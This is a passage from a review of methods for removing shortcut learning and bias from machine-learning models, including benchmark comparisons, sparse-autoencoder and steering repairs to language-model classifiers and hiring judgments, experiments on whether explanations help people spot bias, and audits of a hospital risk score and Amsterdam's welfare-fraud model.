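In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these three repairs with deep feature reweighting (DFR) and group DRO on five image datasets:

- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: is a celebrity smiling? The shortcut is how opaque an added watermark is.
- Blond: is a celebrity blond? The shortcut is gender.
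- Camelyon17: does breast-cancer tissue appear in the image? The shortcut is the hospital's colour cast.
- Follicles: is a follicle primordial or growing? The shortcut is size.

They cut the first four datasets to 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. They made two versions of each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of each class, so each class had 10 exceptions. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut feature appeared in half the images of one class and only 10 images of the other. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The follicle dataset kept its natural proportions and had 1,507 images.

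The table gives percent accuracy on test images. The first number in each cell is the average over the four combinations of class and shortcut, and the second is the worst of the four. DFR, group DRO and the two ClArC methods had true group labels here.

| Data | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
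| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
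| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
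| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine settings but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. The advantage of explanation-based methods as a class also depends on the measure. P-ClArC's average accuracy was four points higher than group DRO's, but their worst-group accuracy was the same.

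### Why the explanation-based methods usually did better

The ordinary repairs had few exceptions to learn from. DFR's balanced set held only 32 images in most settings. The uncorrected model had usually memorized them, so its loss on them was near zero and refitting the last layer changed almost nothing. Group DRO had the same problem because Delzer and Bender applied it to a model they had already trained.

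Delzer and Bender didn't hold back separate images for DFR, because that would have left even fewer for training the model that every method had to correct. This was fair in that most methods got the same data, but Delzer and Bender acknowledge that it probably weakened DFR. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 training images per group, it came within about a point of CFKD.

The ClArC methods need to estimate only one direction from the rare images. CFKD makes more rare images, and their content seems to matter more than their number. In the 2025 paper, adding random variations from the same kind of image generator had no effect on three of the five datasets. When the teacher gave random answers, the model did no better than guessing.

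None of the methods makes up for a lack of data. With the much larger original training set, group DRO and DFR both reached a worst-group accuracy of about 88% on blond hair, while the best result here was 67.9%. A better starting model also narrows the differences between methods. CFKD beat DFR by only about two points when Bender and colleagues tested it on top of UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images. The comparison also leaves out random image distortions, which did best in Tan and colleagues' benchmark.

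### When SpRAy had to supply the labels

True group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the test with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps. SpRAy produced usable labels in only five of the nine settings. Even in those five, automatic clustering almost never worked, and they had to outline the groups by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same.

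SpRAy was nearly perfect on Squares, where the shortcut is simple and obvious. On symmetric Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images it put in the group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark belonged there. It never separated the Blond images by gender.

The rare groups may have been too small and varied to form a pattern, and sometimes another pattern was stronger. SpRAy grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and the Blond images by background colour. These could be real shortcuts that the researchers hadn't intended. If so, SpRAy did find a flaw in the models, but there were no labels to test this.

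Wrong labels hurt RR-ClArC most. Its average accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling, and from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. On symmetric Squares, its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the SpRAy labels there were almost the same as the true ones. A seven-point difference from nearly identical labels suggests that chance strongly affected these results.

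### Choosing a model by two images

Much of that luck came from the validation data. If a rare group has two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. The ClArC methods have many settings, such as which layer to use, so the researchers tried many combinations and kept the one with the best validation average.

Suppose 100 combinations all fail to repair the model, and each resulting model gets each rare image right 10% of the time. If the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one model got both rare images right and looked repaired. Real results aren't independent, but the risk still grows as more combinations are tried.

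Model selection can also miss a better model by chance. On the follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6% on the test images, while one that differed only in how it estimated the direction would have scored 81.1%. With SpRAy labels on the same data, choosing an RR-ClArC model by validation accuracy was about as good as picking one at random.

DFR and group DRO were less exposed to the problem because they had few settings to tune. CFKD avoided it by using feedback accuracy, which relied on the teacher's judgments of about 800 counterfactuals instead of on two images.

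### The teacher

The main reason to be careful with CFKD's lead is its teacher. Delzer and Bender used a second model as the teacher and trained it on balanced data that the other methods never got. In 2023, Bender and colleagues called such a teacher unsuitable for real use, since anyone with balanced data should train the model on it directly. The table therefore measures how well CFKD can pass on a good model's knowledge, on the assumption that a human expert would judge about as well.

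There is some evidence for that assumption. In the 2025 paper, a human teacher also improved the model on Squares, though less than the model teacher did. But almost anyone can tell a dark square from a bright one. When CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender lacked the expertise to tell whether the generated tissue images were wrong. Human teaching also takes considerable time. Four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images means 4,000 judgments, or more than five hours at five seconds each.

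A biased teacher would be a more serious problem for CFKD than a slow one. If a manager who undervalued women's applications were the teacher for a hiring model, the model would learn the manager's bias. Feedback accuracy would still rise, because it measures agreement with the teacher.

The study is also less independent than its title suggests. Bender led the work that introduced CFKD, and both authors worked on the 2025 paper. The two papers report the same CFKD accuracy in all five settings they share, so the 2026 figures don't count as a second confirmation. But DFR scored 71.9% on symmetric Camelyon17 in 2025 and 63.2% in 2026, even though the uncorrected models had the same accuracy. For the follicles, the uncorrected model scored 65.9% in one paper and 72.5% in the other, so CFKD's gain was 18 points in the first case and 11 in the second.

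Each setting used only one starting model, and the differences between the closer competitors are small, so their order could easily change. CFKD's 15-point lead on symmetric Squares is harder to attribute to chance. A study by an independent team using human experts on medical images would be a much better test.

### Removing concepts from language models

Developers can apply the same idea to language models that make or inform decisions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the internal activity of a small language model to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women.

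SHIFT repairs a classifier using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. It finds the features that most affect the classifier's output and shows a person examples of text that activate each one. The person decides which features are irrelevant to the classifier's task, such as one for female pronouns, and SHIFT switches those off. This requires no group labels or balanced data.

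The table shows results on balanced test data, in percent. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

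The retrained version came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, but the task was easy in one respect, since anyone can see that pronouns are irrelevant to being a nurse. Judging whether a feature for career breaks is irrelevant to a hiring decision is much harder. Karvonen and colleagues later replaced the human judge with a language model, but they did so to compare sparse autoencoders rather than to repair systems in use.

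In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open models résumés that differed only in signals of race and gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Instructions to avoid discrimination worked in simple prompts. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

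For open models, they found the internal directions for race and gender from a simple artificial dataset and set each to a neutral value while the model ran, much as P-ClArC does. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, with little loss of general ability. This suggests that a direction learned from artificial text can carry over to realistic résumés. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

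### Can a suppressed concept come back?

The main objection to all these methods except CFKD is that a model can get the same information from other features. For example, when Begley and colleagues penalized their income model's use of recorded sex, it relied on marital status and relationship instead.

Removing a direction can fail in the same way. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, after other researchers had removed a gender direction from them. They had a program sort the words that had leaned most strongly male or female into two clusters. The clusters still matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair. Words such as "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but they were still close to other words associated with women.

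Gender in photos is similarly spread over many cues, including beards, make-up and hairstyles. That may be why P-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy on symmetric Blond only from 38.2% to 38.8%, although eight rare images may also have been too few to find the right direction. Delzer and Bender warn that a concept can also return if a developer retrains the layers before the projection, because the network may learn to represent the shortcut in a new direction that the projection doesn't remove. They froze those layers, so they didn't test this.

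Ross and colleagues also describe a variant of their method that needs no mask. It trains a series of models, penalizing each for relying on the pixels that mattered most to the earlier ones. On the digits, the second model no longer used the grey squares as a shortcut. By the last round, when the penalty covered much more of the image, some models were using them again.

SHIFT provides the best evidence against the objection. It retrained the classifier on the original data, in which gender still predicted profession perfectly. If enough information about gender had remained, retraining would have pushed the classifier to use it, but the classifier's output matched gender only 52% of the time. SHIFT may have done better than the projection methods because it switched off many features instead of one direction. The test also used a small model and only two professions.

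The hiring result does less to rule out bias through proxies. Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to a candidate's college when it hinted at race. A test that swaps only the names keeps the college, address and career history the same for both candidates, so it can't detect a model that disadvantages a group through those details. To detect such bias, an employer would have to compare interview rates and errors between groups on real applications after the repair.

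CFKD adds cases that break the link between a concept and the label, rather than suppressing the concept, so a proxy can't simply replace the concept in those cases. Its weakness is instead that it only corrects shortcuts the generator happens to alter. Delzer and Bender gave each dataset one intended shortcut and left open how well any of the methods would work with several at once.

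## Experiments with people: do explanations help them notice and correct bias?

Several of the repairs in the last section depend on a person, who has to judge altered images or decide which of a model's features are irrelevant. Many predictive systems only advise a human decision-maker, whose oversight is supposed to catch biased predictions. How well people do this may depend on what they see. For the pacemaker patients, a display could include:

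- The model's reasons, such as a heat map that is brightest over the pacemaker.
- Error rates by group, such as 60% for patients with a pacemaker and 5% for patients on general wards.
- Background detail, such as who built the model and how many X-rays they used.

People can be shown the reasons for a model's predictions, its error rates for each group, or background detail. Only the error rates show who is worse off, and only the reasons point to a possible cause. Researchers have tested all three on people but have rarely compared them directly. They have also given participants different tasks, asking them to rate a model's fairness, name the group it treats worst, or make fairer decisions with its help.

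### Accurate detail that hides a discriminatory rule

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right for 93.7% of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, because nearly everyone passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would be right for 94.8%, so most of the Black men must have passed.

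The researchers randomly assigned 83 people, recruited online, to one of three displays. The first showed a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. The second added accuracy statistics, and the third also had charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of three similar past candidates with their real exam results. All of this information was correct. Each participant predicted the results of eight candidates and then rated the model.

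People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. A larger share of their errors also matched the model's prediction, 89.3% compared with 75.3%. With the barest display, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender, a higher share than with either fuller display. This group also gave the model the lowest rating for fairness across races, 3.9 out of 7 compared with 4.8 in both other groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule, and only three people came close to part of it.

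Correll and colleagues deliberately left out everything that would have exposed the model, so their experiment is not evidence that good explanations mislead people. A feature-importance chart would have shown that the model used only race and gender. Error rates by group would have shown how often it was wrong about Black men. For similar candidates, they showed real results instead of the model's predictions because the predictions might also have exposed it. The experiment tests the effect of irrelevant information, and its practical lesson is that a buyer should not take a full dashboard as a sign of a sound model.

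The study also had no fair model for comparison. Some of the 12 people who raised race or gender might have raised them about any program that judges law graduates from a profile that lists both.

### When people see the model's reasons

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that gave a model's real reasons. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from the model. The loan records were real, but the researchers added a gender to each applicant so that women were more often late. One version of the model used gender directly, and another used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

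About three in five participants saw a bar chart showing how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Everyone judged ten applicants. The model approved three of the five men and two of the five women. The researchers then told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold commonly used to detect discrimination. Some people in the university version also learned which universities were linked to women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

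The table shows the significant effects. The first row compares people with and without the chart, and the other rows compare the same people before and after the disclosure.

| What was added | Gender used: saw unfairness | Gender used: decisions | University used: saw unfairness | University used: decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons | More often | Less equal | No change | Less equal |
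| Approval gap, no reasons | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Approval gap and link to women, no reasons | – | – | More often | No change |
| Approval gap, with reasons | No change | No change | More often | More equal |
| Approval gap and link to women, with reasons | – | – | More often | More equal |

Seeing explanations helped people notice that the model used gender, yet they approved fewer women than people who saw none. In the university version, explanations did not make people more likely to recognize the bias, and those who saw them again approved fewer women. Some came to rate the colleges as the model did, including one who wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college". After the disclosure, a few people still deferred to the model, including one who reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason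 to".

The improvement in the last two rows mostly undid the harm from the reasons. People given both the reasons and the disclosures recognized unfairness more often than people given neither, but their decisions were no more equal. The disclosure always came second, so some of the change may also reflect practice. Goyal and colleagues had no group that judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure.

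The explanations made approvals less equal but raised accuracy, as one might expect given that the researchers had made gender predictive of repayment. An evaluation based only on accuracy would have judged the explanations a success.

In a trial published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) puts the clinicians' accuracy without AI at 73%. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the same title (2023). Predictions from systematically biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

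The explanations gave clinicians a clue to the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The result fits the blinded study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which heat maps made people a little more doubtful of a faulty model but did not lead them to reject it.

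### When people see rates by group

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human-resources staff and 35 job seekers a dashboard, designed with experts from the field, about a system that suggests vacancies to candidates. The 10,000 candidates were artificial, with biases by age, gender and language built in, so the researchers knew which biases were present.

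The dashboard scored each group on four measures and combined them into an overall fairness score, with weights the user could change. Two compared how often the system suggested vacancies to different groups. If it suggests a vacancy to 30% of women and 40% of men, the "impact ratio" is 0.75. The other two measured whether similar candidates got the same result, and whether changing a candidate's gender or another sensitive attribute would change the result. None of the four was an error rate, so the dashboard did not show whether the suggestions were right.

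Participants chose an attribute and named the group that fared worst on it. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 gave unclear answers (typically "gender" instead of "women") and 14 were wrong. They did much better than participants in the experiments with reasons, but their task was easier. The dashboard had already calculated the scores, and its home page displayed the three groups with the most bias. Anyone who picked gender also had only two answers to guess between. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done as well with a plain table.

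Participants could find the worst-off group without understanding the scores. The median result on a test of how the measures and the overall score worked was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. That is a gain of less than half a point out of 12.5, and some of it could come from taking the same test twice. Neither test result predicted who named the right group. Verheyden and colleagues report only one significant predictor from their main measures, time spent on the tasks, although successful participants were also somewhat younger.

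People's confidence was also a poor guide to how much they understood. Those already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard much better (a correlation of 0.51), but their test scores were only slightly higher, if at all (0.20). Human-resources staff did no better than job seekers. This matters if an organization wants its staff to choose between fairness measures, because they need to know what each one means.

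The dashboard also had a diagram of how the attributes were related, meant for tracing the cause of a bias. Only ten people used it when asked to trace a cause. Of the seven who called it the most helpful part of the dashboard, two had used it for that task.

People who read group rates correctly may still not regard a difference as bias. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) described a cancer test to 85 people, most of whom had some knowledge of machine learning. In one question, a model trained only on "Race A" was 88% accurate and a model trained only on "Race B" was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

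When the separate models differed like this, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it clearly higher than the system with 83% accuracy for both races, but its lead over the system with 88% for both was less certain. This preference is surprising because 88% for both would have been better for Race B and no worse for Race A. When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, they preferred equal accuracy. The preference for keeping the gap was weaker when the worse-served race had less training data, which suggests that participants considered whether the gap came from a harder task or from poor data collection.

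The participants rated hypothetical systems, and 85 of the 380 people who started the survey remained in the sample. Still, a display of group error rates might lead some users to accept a gap as natural unless it also gives them some idea of the cause.

### A bias display for parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 people, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, to decide whether to grant parole. Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias next to each decision.

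The chart mixed a group error rate with reasons. A dashed line marked the gap in precision between two ethnic groups, where precision is the share of people the AI would deny parole who do reoffend. Bars showed how much each feature contributed to that gap. The researchers describe a way to calculate the contributions from a real model:

contribution of feature j = S − average S after shuffling feature j

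Here S is the precision gap. If shuffling the number of prior crimes among the defendants reduces the gap from 20 points to 12, that feature contributes 8 points.

In the experiment, however, the charts were randomly generated, half showing high bias and half low. By design, the AI recommended granting and denying parole equally often for each combination of race, sex and actual reoffending, so it was right half the time for every group. The criminal histories were also balanced across race and sex. Participants therefore had no biased advice to correct, and the experiment could only test whether a warning about bias changes how people decide.

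| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Precision when denying parole | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

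Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly reduced bias by race and by sex compared with working alone. But the number of decisions doubled from each condition to the next, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap, not its direction. Someone who decided alone judged only four Black and four white candidates, so one more correct decision in one group than in the other made a gap of 25 percentage points.

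The row for chance, which is not from the paper, assumes a person who is right 60% of the time for everyone. The expected gap falls by about half only because there are more decisions to average over. The measured gaps are no larger than those expected by chance in any condition, so there is little sign that participants were already biased or that the chart helped. Daish and colleagues write that they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers of decisions beforehand and found it non-significant, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They could check this by comparing the same number of decisions from each condition.

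The rise in precision has a similar problem. Half of the candidates reoffended, so decisions that are 60% accurate overall must have a combined precision of at least 55%. The average per person was only 45.3%, which suggests that people who granted everyone parole, and so had no precision to measure, may have been counted as zero. Fewer people would do that over 32 decisions than over eight.

The loss of usability was significant and is easier to believe. Even after an introductory video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias in the chart only about 65% of the time and its direction about 60% of the time.

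### What people make of automatically discovered subgroups

These displays all used groups that someone had already recorded. With slice discovery tools such as Domino, a person often has to work out what the images in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies to check whether people do this correctly.

Researchers trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photos and showed 15 computer-science students groups of 20 images from three sources: Domino, a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and a random selection of the model's errors. The students did not know which source each group came from. For each group, they wrote down what kind of image they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza, producing 180 hypotheses in total.

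To test a hypothesis, the researchers searched for other images that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on images of the same object in general. They found enough images to test 136 hypotheses. The last two columns show how the results change with other ways of choosing and comparing the images.

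| Source of the images | Images that fitted the description | Hypotheses correct | Compared with every image of the object | With a different image search as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 8.8 of 20 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 of 20 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 of 20 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino was significantly better than random errors under every method of checking, while PlaneSpot's advantage was not significant. The three stayed in the same order, but the share of correct hypotheses depended heavily on the method of checking. The test may also have favored Domino, because Domino groups images with CLIP, which the researchers also used to search for new images.

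Descriptions that fitted most of a group's images were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in a group found by Domino or PlaneSpot, 60% were correct, about the same as for all descriptions of the two tools' groups. The tools look for errors, so they may select the few photos of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. Three students saw each group, and they often disagreed. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the two tools' groups.

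The study was small and was about airplanes and broccoli rather than people. But it gives another reason to test a description on new cases before acting on it, as with the X-ray groups that Bissoto and colleagues found.

### The comparison that is missing

| Study | What people saw | Who judged | What counted as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correll and colleagues | Background detail | 83 people online | Doubting a discriminatory model |
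| Goyal and colleagues | Reasons, then approval rates | 350 people online | Seeing unfairness, approving men and women equally |
| Verheyden and colleagues | Scores by group | 70 HR staff and job seekers | Naming the worst-off group |
| Daish and colleagues | Simulated bias and its sources | 48 people online | Smaller gaps in their own decisions |
| Johnson and colleagues | Groups of misread images | 15 computer-science students | A true description of where the model fails |

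Most people found the bias in Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard, and most missed it in Correll and colleagues' displays. One likely reason is that the dashboard's users were looking for bias, while the people using the displays were predicting exam results. The number of cases also matters. The dashboard summarized thousands of candidates, but ten loan decisions give very little evidence of whether a model is biased. If a model approved men and women at random with equal probability, a sample of five men and five women would still show a gap in approvals at least as large as the one in Goyal and colleagues' experiment about three times out of four.

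How success was measured explains more of the differences between these results than participants' expertise does. Explanations did not help the clinicians, and human-resources staff did no better than job seekers. In the loan experiment, participants noticed the unfairness more often but still approved fewer women, so measuring only their opinions would have led to the opposite conclusion from counting only their approvals.

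None of these studies compares showing people explanations with showing them group error rates for the same biased model. Goyal and colleagues came closest, but they disclosed approval rates rather than error rates. A user can explain a lower approval rate for women by assuming that women repay less often. It is harder to explain away a figure showing that, among applicants who would have repaid, the model rejects women more often than men, though the cancer survey suggests that some people would accept that too.

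A direct test would randomly assign people to see no explanation, the model's reasons, its error rates by group, or both, and give everyone the same number of decisions. Half the people seeing each display would work with a fair model, to measure how often people see bias that isn't there. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of people who correctly identify a biased model, the study would need about 150 people per display for each model, or about 1,200 participants across four displays and two models.

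## Audits of systems in use, and what they contribute to accountability

The participants in those experiments mostly judged invented or simulated systems, and no real loan or parole decisions depended on their answers. Auditors of systems in use study decisions that affect real people, and can sometimes compare predictions with actual outcomes. In the two best-documented cases in this section, a hospital risk score and a city's welfare model, explanations of individual predictions played almost no part in finding the fault.

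### A health-care score that predicted cost

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital, using records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm computed the score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether they would benefit.

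At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same scores.

The cause was the outcome the developer chose to predict. The program was for people with high medical needs, but the algorithm predicted medical costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The researchers point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to how the health system treats Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient.

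As a predictor of cost, the score showed little racial bias. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who tested calibration only against cost, the outcome the developer had chosen, would have passed the algorithm.

A feature attribution would probably also have missed the racial disparity. It would have divided each predicted cost among past bills, diagnoses and medications and assigned nothing to race, and every number could have been correct. Attributions explain how a model predicts its target, not whether the target is the right one. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing groups on health data that the algorithm's developer had not used as the target. They could identify the cause because they also knew that the algorithm predicted cost.

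To test the effect of changing the target, they trained new models on the same kind of data, again without race. The table shows who scored in the top 3%.

| Model predicts | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the purpose is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable for a program meant partly to reduce them, but cite evidence that such programs don't reduce costs overall.

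The study's better-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was predicting, which would not be available to a real model, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

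A reply quoted by Healthcare Finance News called the researchers' conclusions misleading because the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In the study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection at the same rate within each score band would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore could have corrected the score but hardly did, much as the overseers in the experiments often failed to correct biased advice.

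Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the published study did not name the algorithm or its developer, and that eight large insurers declined to comment. A patient could not have learned from the study whether the algorithm had scored them.

### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among them and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. An investigation can be harsh, since officials may request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

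The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model from the same family as the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It used 15 features, none of which recorded gender, ethnic background or other protected attributes, though the developers knew that some might still be proxies for these attributes. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

They trained the model on past investigations, in which staff had marked more than half of the applications as "investigation-worthy". In ordinary work, staff flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that these labels involved subjective judgment. If staff had been too suspicious of foreign applicants, the model could learn that bias from the labels.

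The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first model. A "wrong" flag is one for an application that did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

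The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation according to the labels. An imperfect model can't satisfy all these measures at once when the base rates are that far apart.

The city chose to equalize the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. This measure is also more practical, since it requires the true outcome only for people the model flagged, while the third requires it for everyone. To get those outcomes, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants.

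In that test, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The existing human process had different biases, wrongly investigating women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications marked as worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the rest. This nearly equalized the share of wrong flags for the two groups. But the gap in the last measure grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not tried to correct.

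From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on all incoming applications. Most of the biases had reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly went up, and investigations were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

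Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would be expected when more than half of the training cases were positive. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have fitted the old applications and overcorrected on the new ones. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months.

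The city and the journalists found each bias by using the results of investigations to count errors in each group, not by reading the model. A readable model should have made it easier to trace a gap between groups to particular features, but the Lighthouse analysis doesn't report that anyone did this.

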